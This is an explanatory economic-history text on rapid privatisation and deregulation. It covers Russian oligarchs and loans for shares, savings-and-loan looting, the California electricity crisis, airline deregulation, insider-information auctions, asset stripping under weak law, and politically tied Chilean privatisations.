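Winning an auction gave a banker a large stake, but usually not the whole company. Other investors held shares in the parent company and in the subsidiaries that produced the oil or metal. From 1996 to about 1999, the new owners worked to get rid of these investors, often through dilution, in which a company issues many new shares to buyers friendly to the main owner. An outsider with 12 of a company's 100 shares owns 12 percent. If the company issues 200 more to the owner's associates at a low price, the outsider's stake falls to 4 percent.

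Yukos used various tricks to reduce the holdings of Kenneth Dart, an American investor who owned about 12 percent of three of its subsidiaries, and eventually settled with him. Khodorkovsky said Dart had blocked restructuring to get bought out at an inflated price. According to Guriev and Rachinsky, Khodorkovsky and Potanin were still expropriating outside investors as late as 1999.

In *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* (2000), Reinier Kraakman, Bernard Black and Anna Tarassova, three lawyers who had supported rapid privatisation, blamed its failure on the lack of controls on self-dealing, which means using control of a company to make deals that benefit oneself at its expense. They argued that fast mass privatisation will probably lead to massive self-dealing by managers and controlling shareholders unless a country already has good means of restraining it. They thought it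 implausible that a country just leaving central planning would have the necessary courts, regulators and disclosure rules. They also argued that the sale of the largest companies made matters worse, because it gave people skilled at self-dealing more assets to exploit and wealth with which to resist reform.

Treisman agrees that the winners used both fair and unfair methods to force out minority shareholders, but he denies that they ruined the companies. Yukos and Sibneft hired Western oil service firms, and Khodorkovsky brought in 20 executives from abroad. From 1999 to 2003, oil output rose by 62 percent at the companies that oligarchs had bought in loans for shares, 46 percent at the two companies under "red directors" (Soviet-era managers), and 15 percent at three state-owned companies. Yukos's reported pre-tax profits were 36 times as high in 2001 as in 1996, though some of that increase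 may reflect more honest accounting.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, partly because they cover different years. Kraakman and colleagues published in 2000, after the worst of the squeeze-outs and before most of the recovery. The oligarchs' incentives had also changed. Someone who controls a company but owns little of it gains more from a dollar he diverts than from a dollar of profit, most of which goes to others. Once he owns nearly all of it, he has much less reason to steal from it. By 2003, oligarchs held 79 percent of the average firm they controlled. Treisman observes that they behaved far worse at firms such as the state airline Aeroflot, where they had influence without full ownership. The improvement therefore came partly after the oligarchs had removed the other shareholders they might have cheated.

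The broader evidence on performance is favourable but thin. Guriev and Rachinsky studied about 1,000 industrial firms and measured how much faster output grew than changes in labour and capital would explain. In 2002, oligarchs' firms did about 8 percent better on this measure than those of other private Russian owners, and foreign-owned firms did 11 percent better. Oligarchs' firms showed no significant difference in earlier years and had started from a lower level of productivity. Guriev and Rachinsky warn that the oligarchs may have picked firms with better prospects or benefited from political connections. They also recorded ownership only once, in 2003. Braguinsky makes a similar criticism in *Postcommunist Oligarchs in Russia*, calling the data a snapshot of just 22 groups.

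None of these comparisons includes the buyers who might have won an honest auction. The poor results of state-owned firms are a reason to privatise, but they don't justify letting a bank sell a company to itself. The red directors' oil companies also grew much faster than the state's. A buyer who paid full price could presumably have hired the same Western oil firms, and the strong results of foreign owners suggest that excluding foreigners hurt performance.

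### Political influence and the return of the state

By June 2003 the ten largest ownership groups held 60.2 percent of Russia's stock market. The equivalent share was below 35 percent in continental Europe, even in small countries, and under 10 percent in the United States and Britain. Indonesia came closest, with 58 percent before the Asian financial crisis of 1997. The oligarchs controlled 72 percent of sales in oil and 80 percent in aluminium, but only 1 percent in natural gas, where the state still owned much of Gazprom.

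Soviet-era managers had turned economic control into political influence well before the bankers did. Treisman attributes years of oil and gas price controls to their lobbying. The controls made billions of dollars for people who could buy cheaply and sell at market prices. Oleg Soskovets, a former metals minister who became first deputy prime minister, obtained tax exemptions for the metals industry worth, by one estimate, about 2 percent of GDP. In the three years after loans for shares, by contrast, the oligarchs lost most of their political fights, including one to stop the government collecting their companies' tax debts.

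The oligarchs became better organised after 2000, when they took over the country's main industrial lobby, the Russian Union of Industrialists and Entrepreneurs. It drafted legislation and met regularly with President Putin. Guriev and Rachinsky found that it pushed hard for lower taxes and land reform, which also helped others, but much less for banking reform or a strong competition authority, either of which would have helped new rivals. This is close to what Stigler's theory predicts. Carmakers also won tariffs on used foreign cars, which let them charge an extra $2,000 to $4,000 for cars that sold for $4,000 to $8,000.

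The oligarchs were vulnerable because few Russians thought they deserved their wealth. In a July 2003 poll, 88 percent of respondents said that all large fortunes had illegal origins, and 77 percent wanted to revise the results of privatisation fully or partly. Loans for shares can't explain all of this, since privatisation was even more unpopular in Hungary, where it had been carried out with relatively little controversy. *Let's Get Privatization Right This Time Around* (2010), an opinion piece in The Moscow Times, calls the scheme economically the most successful Russian privatisation but concedes that political acceptance proved more important.

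In July 2000 Putin offered the leading oligarchs an unwritten pact under which he would leave their property alone if they paid their taxes and did not use their power against him. Khodorkovsky then funded opposition parties and publicly criticised corruption in Putin's administration. Police arrested him in October 2003. The tax authorities sent Yukos enormous bills, and its shares fell to about a fifth of their earlier price. The state oil company Rosneft took over Yukos's main production unit at the end of 2004, and Gazprom bought Sibneft in 2005.

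The government had broken up what had become one of Russia's most transparent companies, without making it any fairer how people acquired property. Putin's associates gained from the change. Stanislav Markus, who studies Russian business elites, lists Putin's friends among the super-rich closest to power. Officials could also now demand more from the oligarchs who had kept their companies. In 2003, the Kremlin renovated a palace in St Petersburg for $300 million, although a private firm had offered to do it for $56 million. Oligarchs paid for the work with "voluntary" donations of $10 million each.

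## What happened when rules were lifted suddenly?

Deregulation can also transfer control quickly, without any sale. In the United States, the deregulation of savings and loans in the early 1980s and of Californian electricity in the late 1990s let fairly small groups make large gains at the public's expense. Airline deregulation, which Congress passed in 1978, served customers better, at least at first. The results depended mostly on who would bear the losses and whether customers could refuse a bad price.

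### Savings and loans

A savings and loan association, or thrift, took deposits from local savers and lent the money as long-term, fixed-rate mortgages. When interest rates rose steeply around 1980, thrifts had to pay more for deposits than they earned on their old mortgages. *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, counts 415 insolvent thrifts at the end of 1982, with $220 billion in assets. Closing them would have cost about $25 billion, but the separate federal fund that insured thrifts had only $6.3 billion. The Reagan administration opposed spending public money on the problem, so the government let insolvent thrifts stay open and try to earn their way back to solvency.

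Two federal laws gave American savings and loans, or thrifts, more freedom in how they raised and lent money. A 1980 law began to phase out the limits on deposit interest and raised the insured amount from $40,000 to $100,000 per account. It also gave thrifts more freedom to lend for buying and developing land. The Garn–St Germain Act of 1982 allowed commercial lending and removed the limit on the size of a loan relative to the value of the property, so a thrift could finance a developer's entire project. Some states went further. California, for example, let the thrifts it chartered invest in real estate without limit.

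The thrifts' regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, also relaxed its own rules. It had required owners to maintain capital equal to 5 percent of insured deposits. By January 1982 it had cut this to 3 percent and given new thrifts 20 years to reach it. An investor with $2 million could build a thrift with $1.3 billion in assets within a year. The Board had also required federally chartered thrifts that issued stock to have at least 400 shareholders, none holding more than 10 percent. From April 1982 one person could own the whole thrift and pay for it with land instead of cash.

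Supervision was already weak. The Bank Board's examiners earned an average of $24,775 in 1984, compared with $37,900 at the Federal Reserve, and thrifts regularly hired away the experienced ones. California's state supervisors cut their staff from 178 in 1978 to 44 in 1983. When the Bank Board moved a regional office from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983, the number of examinations in the district fell by a third. Thrift assets nationwide grew by 56 percent between the end of 1982 and the end of 1985, more than twice as fast as bank assets.

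### Why an owner would bankrupt a healthy firm

Most economists explained the losses that followed as gambling. Owners with little of their own money at stake will take big risks, because they keep the winnings and the insurer covers the losses. Akerlof and Romer (1993), in *Looting*, thought this could not explain thrifts that didn't even have borrowers fill in loan applications. Owners who are gambling want their loans to pay off, so they have some reason to check borrowers. These owners behaved as if future losses were somebody else's problem. Akerlof and Romer called this looting, meaning that owners take more out of a firm than it is worth and leave the losses to creditors or taxpayers.

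Their model compares V, what the firm is worth when its owner runs it honestly, with M, the most the owner can take out of it. The owner does best by running the firm well if M is less than V. If M is greater, the owner does best by taking M and letting the firm go bankrupt, even if it was healthy to begin with.

Suppose a thrift has a V of $2 million and an M of $10 million. An honest owner ends up with $2 million. A looter takes in new deposits, pays themselves $10 million, and leaves the thrift owing its depositors $8 million more than it has. The insurance fund repays the depositors in full, and taxpayers make up the difference if the fund runs out, so the looter's extra $8 million comes from the public.

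In practice the public loses much more than the looter gains, because the looter has no reason to care about the rest of the money. Suppose the owner can justify a $10 million payout only by reporting high profits, and produces them by financing buildings that will eventually lose $20 million. The insurer must now cover $28 million, although the owner still gains only $8 million. The other $20 million has been spent on developers' fees and offices that nobody wants. Akerlof and Romer chose the word "looting" because rioters also destroy far more than they carry away.

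Much of what owners took was illegal, so the full model subtracts the expected cost of prosecution and lawsuits from M. In this example, that cost would have to exceed $8 million to deter the owner from looting. The reforms of the early 1980s made looting more attractive. Competition for deposits reduced V, looser accounting raised M, and weak supervision made getting caught less likely.

Sole ownership also made thrifts easier to loot. A thrift's sole owner could still take money from the insurer, whereas Russian oligarchs had less reason to strip a company once they owned nearly all of it.

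Construction loans made it easy to create false profits. A thrift lent a developer enough to buy land, put up a building, collect a fee and pay the interest for several years. In effect, the thrift paid interest to itself out of its own money and recorded it as profit. If an examiner questioned the project's value, the thrift could lend another developer the money to buy the project at a higher price. At Empire Savings and Loan in Texas, thrift owners and developers sold land back and forth at rising prices to support high appraisals. The rules limited how much Empire could lend to any one person, so it eventually offered finder's fees for new "developers".

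The damage spread to honest builders, who took rising land prices as a sign of real demand. In 1985 about 23 percent of office space in Dallas and Fort Worth was vacant, almost the same as in Houston. Yet developers built an estimated 20 million square feet of offices there that year, compared with only 3.5 million in Houston. Houston depended much more on oil, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is hard to explain so much building in a market with so many empty offices.

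Akerlof and Romer found a similar pattern in Chile, which fixed its exchange rate in 1979 and relaxed controls on foreign borrowing. Banks borrowed dollars at about 15 percent and lent them to firms in the same business group, which could earn about 50 percent on loans in pesos. The profits were illusory because the dollar debts would become much harder to repay once the peso fell. The peso fell in 1982, and the government took on much of the foreign debt. The conservatively managed Banco del Estado and the local affiliates of foreign banks avoided the scheme and stayed solvent.

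### How much did looting cost?

Curry and Shibut's *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* puts the total cost of thrift failures from 1986 to 1995 at $152.9 billion. Taxpayers paid $123.8 billion of this, and the thrift industry paid the rest. Ely's *Savings and Loan Crisis* gives almost the same figure for the cost to taxpayers as of the end of 2004. Calavita, Pontell and Tillman's *Fraud and Politics in the Savings and Loan Crisis* puts the cost at $500 billion. Adding decades of interest on the money the government borrowed can double or triple an estimate, but Curry and Shibut regard this as an error. A house bought for $100,000 still costs $100,000, even if the mortgage payments total more than $300,000.

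It is harder to say how much of this was due to looting. Thrifts that investigators suspected of fraud cost the government about $54 billion, but some of that came from old losses on mortgages. Comparing types of owner is more useful. Depositors legally owned the mutual thrifts, so no shareholders could pocket a large payout. Between 1983 and 1988, the failure rate was 8.1 percent for mutual thrifts and 26.8 percent for those with shareholders. Akerlof and Romer calculate that if every thrift had performed like the mutuals after 1982, the crisis would have cost a little under $60 billion in 1993 money, instead of $140 billion.

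Two economists who commented on the paper were not fully convinced. Robert Hall pointed out that it has much better evidence of inflated profits than of what the owners took home. He thought some managers may simply have got caught up in a frenzy of bad lending, although he agreed that the difference between mutual and shareholder-owned thrifts points towards looting. Gregory Mankiw argued that it is hard to distinguish loans that were hopeless when they were made from loans that failed through bad luck. If the price of oil had doubled in 1986 instead of halving, the owners of Texas thrifts might have looked like visionaries. He added that owners who gamble also have good reason to loot, in case the gamble fails.

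The $80 billion difference is therefore better read as the combined cost of looting, gambling and incompetence. Congress's audit office, GAO (1989), reviewed 26 failed thrifts and found that serious weaknesses in internal controls had contributed to virtually all the failures. Such weaknesses make theft easier, but they also make it easier to lose money without any theft.

The thrift industry influenced its own supervision. Thrifts owned the regional Home Loan Banks that oversaw them, and their trade association helped write the law on supervision. One of its lobbyists later admitted that "we probably gave the business too much protection against unwarranted supervisory action". When the Bank Board began trying to crack down in 1984, thrift owners persuaded key members of Congress to oppose it. This is fairly good evidence of regulatory capture by the test of intent and action.

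The evidence is weaker for the deregulation itself. According to the FDIC, experts had recommended it since the early 1970s, along with stronger supervision and reform of deposit insurance, which Congress left out. The administration also had its own reason to delay closing hundreds of thrifts, because closing them would have increased the federal deficit.

### California's electricity market

In 1996 California's legislature voted unanimously to open the state's electricity industry to competition, and the new market began operating in 1998. Until then, a few large utilities had generated most of the power they sold, at prices set by regulators. They now sold most of their gas-fired plants to other companies and bought power in hourly auctions. About 85 percent of it went through the Power Exchange, where buyers and sellers submitted bids a day ahead. A separate body, the Independent System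 Operator, ran the grid and a last-minute market that kept supply and demand in balance.

The reform freed wholesale prices but froze retail prices for most customers. The utilities could keep the difference to pay off old investments that might not survive competition. This suited them as long as wholesale power was cheap. But households had no reason to use less when wholesale prices rose, and the utilities had to buy whatever their customers used, even at a loss.

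Even a moderately large supplier can control the price in such a market because electricity is very costly to store. Suppose Californians need 30,000 megawatts on a hot afternoon and all the available plants can produce 31,000. A company that owns 3,000 of those megawatts knows its rivals can supply only 28,000. The state has to buy at least 2,000 megawatts from that company, which can therefore ask for any price up to the official cap. The usual measures of concentration would not show this power, since in July 1999 none of the companies that had bought the utilities' plants owned more than about a tenth of the capacity on the grid.

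The average price on the Power Exchange rose from about $24 per megawatt-hour in June 1999 to $120 in June 2000 and $166 that August. Power also became more expensive to produce, as the prices of natural gas and pollution permits rose. To measure how much of the price increase came from these higher costs, Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak (2002), in *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market*, estimated what power would have cost each hour if every company had run each plant whose costs the market price covered. They repeated the calculation 100 times for each hour to allow for random breakdowns.

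| Part of wholesale spending | June–October 1999 ($bn) | June–October 2000 ($bn) | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production costs | 0.95 | 2.43 | 21% |
| Ordinary scarcity profits | 0.71 | 2.10 | 20% |
| Market power | 0.38 | 4.45 | 59% |
| Total | 2.04 | 8.98 | 100% |

Even in a perfectly competitive market, the owners of cheaper plants make ordinary scarcity profits, because every seller receives the price needed to bring the most expensive necessary plant into use. The cost of market power is the extra amount that buyers paid because prices were above that level.

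The market-power figure is what remains after Borenstein and colleagues account for the other causes, so it also includes the effects of confusion and badly designed rules. But they found that prices barely exceeded estimated costs from December to April in either winter, when power was plentiful. If the excess came only from underestimating costs, it should have appeared in those months too.

Sellers were not much more aggressive in 2000 than in 1998 and 1999. At similar levels of demand for power from California's own gas-fired plants, prices exceeded costs by about the same percentage. But late-summer imports fell by almost half from the year before, so demand on those plants rose by about three-quarters, even though total demand grew by only 6 percent. Costs also nearly tripled, so the same percentage markup brought in far more money. *Diagnosing Market Power in California's Restructured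 Wholesale Electricity Market* (Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak, 2000) had already estimated from earlier data that market power was adding about 16 percent to the cost of power. The market had been vulnerable before the crisis, but the mild lack of competition was not yet expensive enough to cause alarm.

The simplest way to exploit the market was to withhold power, which a company could do without conspiring with anyone. Suppose a company owns ten plants, each of which produces one megawatt-hour an hour at a cost of $50, and the price is $60. Its profit is $100 an hour. If it shuts one plant and the price rises to $100, its profit from the other nine is $450 an hour.

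Other schemes exploited gaps between the markets. Traders sent power out of California and brought it back as imports, which could escape the price cap. They also scheduled deliveries that would appear to overload the grid, then collected payments for relieving the congestion. The energy company Enron became notorious for such schemes, which its traders gave names like "Death Star". Borenstein, Bushnell and colleagues found in *Trading Inefficiencies in California's Electricity Markets* that one large buyer had also tried to use its market power to influence prices. This, along with constantly changing rules, made it harder for traders to close the gap between day-ahead and last-minute prices.

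By January 2001 the utilities were running out of money. The Power Exchange closed, the state began buying power for the utilities' customers, and parts of California had rolling blackouts. Pacific Gas and Electric, the largest utility, filed for bankruptcy in April. Prices fell after federal regulators limited them across the western states in June. Electricity customers and taxpayers eventually paid much of the cost.

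Unlike looting, market power mostly moved money from buyers to sellers. Of the $4.45 billion that buyers overpaid in the summer of 2000, only about $350 million was wasted by running costlier plants in place of cheaper ones. The utilities had pressed for the terms of the 1996 law that let them recover their old investments, but the freeze later ruined one of them. The companies that gained most had bought their plants after the law passed. The market was open to exploitation, but these companies' gains alone do not show that they had captured the reform.

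### Airlines after 1978

From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American states, on which routes and at what fares. It admitted no new major airline in 40 years. Airlines that flew only within Texas or California were outside its control and charged much less, so reformers had good evidence that competition could work. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 phased out control over routes and fares and abolished the Board at the end of 1984. Safety regulation continued under a separate agency.

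New airlines entered the market quickly. People Express began flying from Newark in 1981 with very low fares, and established airlines had to respond. Average fares fell after adjusting for inflation, although they had also been falling before deregulation, and cheaper fuel helped later in the decade. Airlines could also fail. Braniff expanded recklessly as soon as it was allowed to and stopped flying in 1982. Its shareholders and creditors bore most of the losses, which gave other investors a reason to be careful.

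The established airlines gradually found ways to protect themselves. American and United owned the computer systems that most travel agents used to book flights, and listed their own flights first until the Board banned the practice in 1984. Frequent-flyer schemes discouraged business travellers from switching, and long leases on airport gates kept rivals out. In 1986 the Department of Transportation approved two large mergers over the Justice Department's objections, which left Northwest dominant in Minneapolis and TWA in St Louis. Passengers starting from such hubs tended to pay more than those on comparable trips elsewhere. After another wave of mergers between 2008 and 2013, four airlines carried about four-fifths of domestic passengers.

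### What made the difference?

| | Thrifts | California electricity | Airlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public guarantee** | The government insured deposits. | Generators had none, but utilities had to buy whatever their customers used. | Most debts had none, but the government insured pensions. |
| **Ease of entry** | Easy | Slow, because new plants take years to build | Easy at first, then harder at dominated hubs |
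| **Could a few sellers set prices?** | No, thousands of thrifts competed. | Yes, when supply was tight | Increasingly, on some routes |

Easy entry for new firms helped airline passengers but made the thrift crisis worse. A new airline had to persuade investors to risk their money and passengers to buy tickets, while a new thrift could attract almost unlimited deposits by offering the highest interest rate, because insured savers did not need to ask how it would pay them. Honest thrifts had to match reckless thrifts' rates, which hurt their profits. More competition is therefore a poor remedy when all the competitors can put public money at risk.

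In California, new electricity suppliers entered the market too slowly to help. High prices encourage companies to build power stations, but a station that opens in three years does not restrain a supplier today. By contrast, an airline can move an aircraft to a profitable route within weeks.

Airlines also had one important public guarantee, because a federal agency backed their pension schemes. This tempted them to promise benefits that taxpayers might have to pay for. TWA had one of the country's most underfunded schemes, yet according to Akerlof and Romer, it offered its workers $100 million in higher benefits while it was bankrupt.

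The customers who might have restrained the thrifts and the power companies had little reason to. Insured savers' deposits were safe even if their thrift failed, and most Californian households paid the same rate for power at any hour, however scarce it was. Air passengers, by contrast, saw the fare before they bought a ticket, and on most routes in the early 1980s they could choose another airline or stay at home.

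## Why do fast transfers favour those already in position?

Insiders usually know what an asset is worth and can pay for it before others can. If the courts are weak, the new owners may earn more by stripping a firm than by building it up, which gives them little reason to want better courts. They can also use the profits to buy political influence that outlasts the government that made the sale. All of this can happen in slow transfers too, but speed makes some of it worse.

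### Private information and scarce cash

*Competitive bidding and proprietary information* (Engelbrecht-Wiggans, Milgrom and Weber, 1983) analyses auctions in which one bidder knows more than the others about the value of the asset. In a simple case, a government is selling a factory that is equally likely to be worth 20 or 180, so its average value is 100. The factory's manager knows which it is, and one outside investor knows only the odds. Each submits a sealed bid, and the higher bidder buys the factory at the price they bid.

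The outsider can't safely bid a little under the average. If they always bid 60, the manager will bid 61 for a good factory and let a bad one go. The outsider would then win only bad factories, and lose 40 on each. Economists call this the winner's curse. But never bidding is also a mistake, because the manager would then offer very little, and an outsider who bid slightly more could make a large profit. The outsider therefore has to bid cautiously and unpredictably.

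The manager bids 20 for a bad factory, and somewhere between 20 and 100 for a good one. Call the outsider's bid b. Half the time the factory is bad, and the outsider wins it and loses b − 20. The other half of the time it is good, and the outsider gains 180 − b, but only if the manager has bid less than b. The outsider breaks even at every bid if the chance that the manager bids less than b for a good factory is

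(b − 20) / (180 − b).

This chance is one-third when b is 60 and reaches 1 when b is 100, so the manager never bids more than 100. If the manager tended to bid less, the outsider could make money by bidding a little higher, while a manager who tended to bid more would pay more than necessary.

The outsider bids 20 half the time and otherwise bids between 20 and 100, with the bids spread so that the chance of a bid below b is 80 / (180 − b). A manager who bids b for a good factory, worth 180, gains 180 − b if they win, so their expected gain is 80 whatever they bid in that range. Half the factories are bad and the manager gains nothing from those, so the manager's average gain is 40. The outsider gains nothing on average, and the government gets the remaining 60 for a factory worth 100 on average.

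The outsider wins a good factory a quarter of the time, but the profit only offsets the losses from overpaying for bad ones. So an outsider getting a bargain is weak evidence that a sale was fair.

If the government publishes the value before the auction, the two bidders bid the price up to 20 for a bad factory or 180 for a good one, and the government gets 100 on average. The table compares this with other ways of selling the same factory.

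| Conditions of the sale | Seller's average price | Insiders' average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Value secret, manager is the only bidder, minimum price 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Value secret, one outsider bids | 60 | 40 |
| Value secret, ten outsiders bid | 60 | 40 |
| Value secret, two insiders compete | 100 | 0 |
| Value published, outsider can pay in full | 100 | 0 |
| Value published, outsider has only 50 | 35 | 65 |

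Ten outsiders are no better for the seller than one, because they all have the same reason to be cautious. A second insider helps the seller much more, as long as the two insiders really compete.

Publishing the value doesn't help much if outsiders have little money. An outsider with only 50 can't stop the manager from buying a good factory for just over 50, even though everyone knows it is worth 180. The outsider could borrow the rest, but a lender needs courts that will enforce the loan and time to check the factory. Most Russians in 1992 had neither savings nor credit.

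*An Empirical Study of an Auction with Asymmetric Information* (Hendricks and Porter, 1988) tested the theory on US government auctions of oil and gas leases off the coasts of Louisiana and Texas. Some of the tracts were next to an area where a company had already found a deposit. That company knew a good deal from its own drilling, while its rivals relied on seismic surveys and what they could see of its production. These tracts were worth more than twice as much on average as tracts in unexplored areas, yet they attracted fewer bidders. The government captured 66 percent of their value, compared with 77 percent in unexplored areas, where no bidder had much of an advantage.

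The outsiders' results also fit the theory. Outsiders roughly broke even overall, losing money on tracts where no neighbouring company had bid and making money where one had. A tract that the neighbours didn't want was probably poor.

Neighbouring companies apparently did not compete much with one another. Of 74 tracts with more than one neighbour, only 17 received bids from more than one neighbour, and the winners' profits were no lower than on tracts with a single neighbour. Federal law allowed companies to bid together, and they may already have been cooperating to manage the shared deposit. Having several insiders therefore does little to protect the seller if they know each other well.

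The model assumes an honest auction, unlike those the bankers ran in loans for shares. Haste can do a lot of damage even without cheating. A government in a hurry may sell before anyone has audited the accounts. Outside investors, probably foreign ones most of all, need time to inspect the plant and raise money, while the manager can bid almost immediately. In the example, failing to publish the value costs the seller 40, and losing the last outsider costs another 40.

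More time helps only if the seller uses it to inform and attract bidders. Milgrom and Weber (1982), in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*, showed that a seller can raise the expected price through a policy of providing expert appraisals. A government can prepare these in advance and then sell quickly. If it takes years but reveals nothing, the insider keeps the whole advantage.

Delay can also reduce what the government earns from a sale. *Determinants of Privatization Prices* (1997), a study of Mexico, found that longer privatisations brought lower prices relative to the firms' assets. The government also spent the equivalent of a third of the auction price on restructuring firms before their sale, and most of these measures did not raise the price. By the study's estimate, the government would have received 71 cents more per dollar of assets, after these costs, if it had sold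 a year faster than average and done no restructuring except dismissing the chief executive. Part of this may be because troubled firms took longer to sell. But prices also depended heavily on how many bidders competed, and the government often restricted who could take part. A fast auction open to many informed bidders may therefore do better than a slow one that keeps them out.

### Stripping assets when the law is weak

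The economists who defended Russia's rapid privatisation expected the new owners to demand secure property rights and reliable courts, because they now had assets to protect. In *After the Big Bang*, Hoff and Stiglitz (2004) explain why owners might not do so. In their model, owners choose whether to build up a firm or strip its assets, and whether to support the rule of law, meaning property rights and contracts that the state enforces predictably for everyone. A companion paper, *The Transition from Communism* (2004), includes a version of the model in which the rule of law is established only if a majority wants it.

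In a hypothetical economy with thousands of owners, each owner can make 60 by stripping a firm of its assets. Building the firm up pays 100 if the courts protect the investment, but only 30 if they don't, because officials or business partners take much of the return.

Owners' expectations about the rule of law are self-fulfilling. If they expect it, building earns them more than stripping assets, so they build. Builders need courts, so a majority comes to support the rule of law and it is established. If owners expect no rule of law, they strip assets because stripping earns them 60 and building only 30. They then have no need of courts, so they don't support the rule of law and it is never established.

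All the owners would prefer 100 to 60, but none can get there alone. An owner who builds while everyone else strips will make 30, and one vote among thousands won't bring about the law. Owners can also have reason to strip without being certain that the law will fail. If they think it will arrive with probability p, building pays 30 + 70p on average, which is more than 60 only if p is above about 43 percent.

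How much an owner gains from honesty here also depends on what other owners do, which is not the case in the model of looting. The owner of a healthy firm may therefore strip its assets simply because they expect other owners to do the same.

In the fuller model, some owners are better at stripping than others. A firm is easier to strip if it has large debts, many minority shareholders, or oil and metals that the owner can sell abroad. A few owners who are good at stripping can then change everyone else's decision. In one numerical example, owners' returns to stripping are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while building pays 1 with the law and 0.25 without it. The probability of getting the law is the square of the share of owners who support it.

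If all the owners support the law, it is certain to arrive and nobody gains by stripping. But if people expect 2 percent of owners to oppose it, the probability of the law falls to about 96 percent and the average return to building falls to 0.97. Nearly 3 percent of owners can now make more by stripping, which lowers the probability again and leads more owners to strip. This continues until two-thirds of owners are stripping and the law has only a one-in-nine chance, although everyone would do better building with the law than stripping without it.

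Hoff and Stiglitz argue that a few owners who would support the law in any case can lead a larger number of others to support it too, and that a few corrupt owners can have the opposite effect. This undermines the reformers' belief that it hardly mattered who received the assets first.

Owners who strip their firms now have reason to oppose good courts later, even with a fortune to protect, because those courts might investigate where the fortune came from. In *Exiting a Lawless State* (2008), Hoff and Stiglitz identify this as the main obstacle to change, since a state under the rule of law cannot forgive theft. Stripping also leaves less of the firm for the courts to protect, and owners who move their money abroad can rely on foreign courts while continuing to benefit from weak ones at home.

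Some evidence from the 1990s fits the model. In a 1999 survey, 73 percent of Russian firms did not trust the legal system to uphold their contracts and property rights, compared with 25 percent in Poland and 23 percent in Estonia. Between 1995 and 2001, capital flight from Russia exceeded $15 billion to $20 billion a year, depending on the measure. But honest owners also move money out of countries where it isn't safe, so we can't tell from these sums how much was stripped.

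Hoff and Stiglitz also suggest that Russia's oil and minerals made asset stripping more attractive. In three countries where fuel and minerals made up more than 20 percent of exports, an average of 68 percent of firms distrusted the legal system, compared with 40 percent in six countries where the share was below 10 percent. But in Moldova, which had the smallest share, 74 percent of firms did. Hoff and Stiglitz accept that their sample is too small for reliable conclusions, and that weak law could itself make a country more dependent on minerals by holding back manufacturing.

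Weak courts don't always lead to asset stripping, as the recovery of the oligarchs' oil companies after 1999 showed. In the simple example, an owner who can make only 20 by stripping, perhaps because few other shareholders are left to cheat, will build even without the law.

Speed makes this problem worse mainly by changing what owners expect. A mass privatisation creates thousands of owners before any court has shown that it will protect them, so they have little reason to think the law has even a 43 percent chance. A government that sells a few firms first can enforce the law there and let later buyers see the result. Freeing prices quickly also contributed to the inflation that wiped out Russian savings. According to Hoff and Stiglitz, the people who gained control of firms therefore used borrowed money, and weak law made it easier to avoid repaying it.

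High interest rates can make stripping a firm more profitable than building it up, whether privatisation is fast or slow. If building yields 100 after two years and the interest rate is 30 percent a year, that 100 is worth only about 59 today. An owner who can strip the firm at once for 60 will do so, even if the rule of law is certain to follow. Hoff and Stiglitz therefore reject the claim that Russia's tight monetary policy was sound and only its institutions were weak, because the policy may have helped to keep those institutions weak.

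Delaying privatisation does not remove the incentive to strip assets. Managers can also strip a factory that the state still owns, as Soviet managers and officials were doing years before the voucher programme. Waiting helps only if the government gains control over managers in the meantime or builds courts that can protect the eventual buyers.

### How early gains become lasting influence

A buyer who gets a state firm cheaply has an unusually profitable position to defend, and the money and contacts to defend it. The political scientist Joel Hellman argued that early winners may even try to stop reform halfway. In Chile, researchers can follow such buyers for more than 20 years, because the country returned to democracy in 1990 after 17 years of dictatorship under Augusto Pinochet.

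*The Privatization Origins of Political Corporations* (Urzúa, Gonzalez and Prem, 2020) began with 387 firms that the regime privatised. Only 50 had published the annual reports needed for the study. These 50 were among Chile's largest companies, and we learn little from it about the other 337.

The researchers measured how far each firm's sale price fell below its book value (its value in the accounts) and checked whether its buyers and directors had worked for the regime. A computer program used these two measures to sort the firms into two groups. In the group of 22 that the researchers call controversial, prices averaged 23 percent below book value, and 96 percent of the firms had buyers with ties to the regime. The other 28 sold for an average of 3 percent above book value, and none had such a buyer.

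These contrasts partly reflect the method, because the program sorted the firms by price and political ties. The grouping has some separate support, since two earlier investigations had named eight of the 50 firms as sold too cheaply, and all eight ended up in the controversial group. But the price measure is rough. No records of bids survive, and the researchers treated a firm that the state returned to its former owners for nothing as if it had sold at full value.

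In October 1988 Pinochet unexpectedly lost a referendum on staying in power. The next day, share prices of the controversial firms fell by about 7 to 8 percentage points relative to those of the other privatised firms. Investors evidently thought the regime had been helping these firms. After eight days, the gap was no longer statistically significant in comparisons that adjusted for size and other differences between the firms.

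The next table shows how often the 28 other firms took various actions, and how much more often the controversial firms took them after adjusting for industry, size, debt and profitability before the sale. The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap this large if there were no real difference.

| Conduct | Other firms | Gap for controversial firms | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan from the state bank, 1988–1990 | 19% | +30 points | 0.05 |
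| Pinochet-era politician on the board, 1995 | 14% | +25 points | 0.07 |
| Pinochet-era politician on the board, 2005 | 22% | −9 points | 0.53 |
| Politician of the new government on the board, 2005 | 7% | +40 points | under 0.01 |
| Legal campaign contributions, 2005–2013 | 36% | +31 points | 0.05 |
| Illegal campaign contributions, 2013 | 18% | +18 points | 0.17 |
| Director named in the Panama Papers | 18% | +36 points | 0.02 |

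The controversial firms were no more likely than the others to borrow from private or foreign banks, so the state bank may have been favouring them. But they already had a smaller lead in state loans before the referendum, and the study doesn't clearly show that the lead grew.

Soon after Pinochet's dictatorship, the controversial firms tended to have its former ministers and senior officials on their boards. By 2005 they had switched to people from the coalition that had opposed it. The influence the firms had gained under Pinochet therefore did not depend on his allies staying in power.

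The mining company SQM, one of the controversial firms, also transferred money to candidates before the 2013 presidential election. The regime had sold SQM to Pinochet's son-in-law. The overall gap in illegal contributions could still be due to chance. The Panama Papers, leaked documents about offshore companies, are weaker evidence of misconduct because using a tax haven can be legal.

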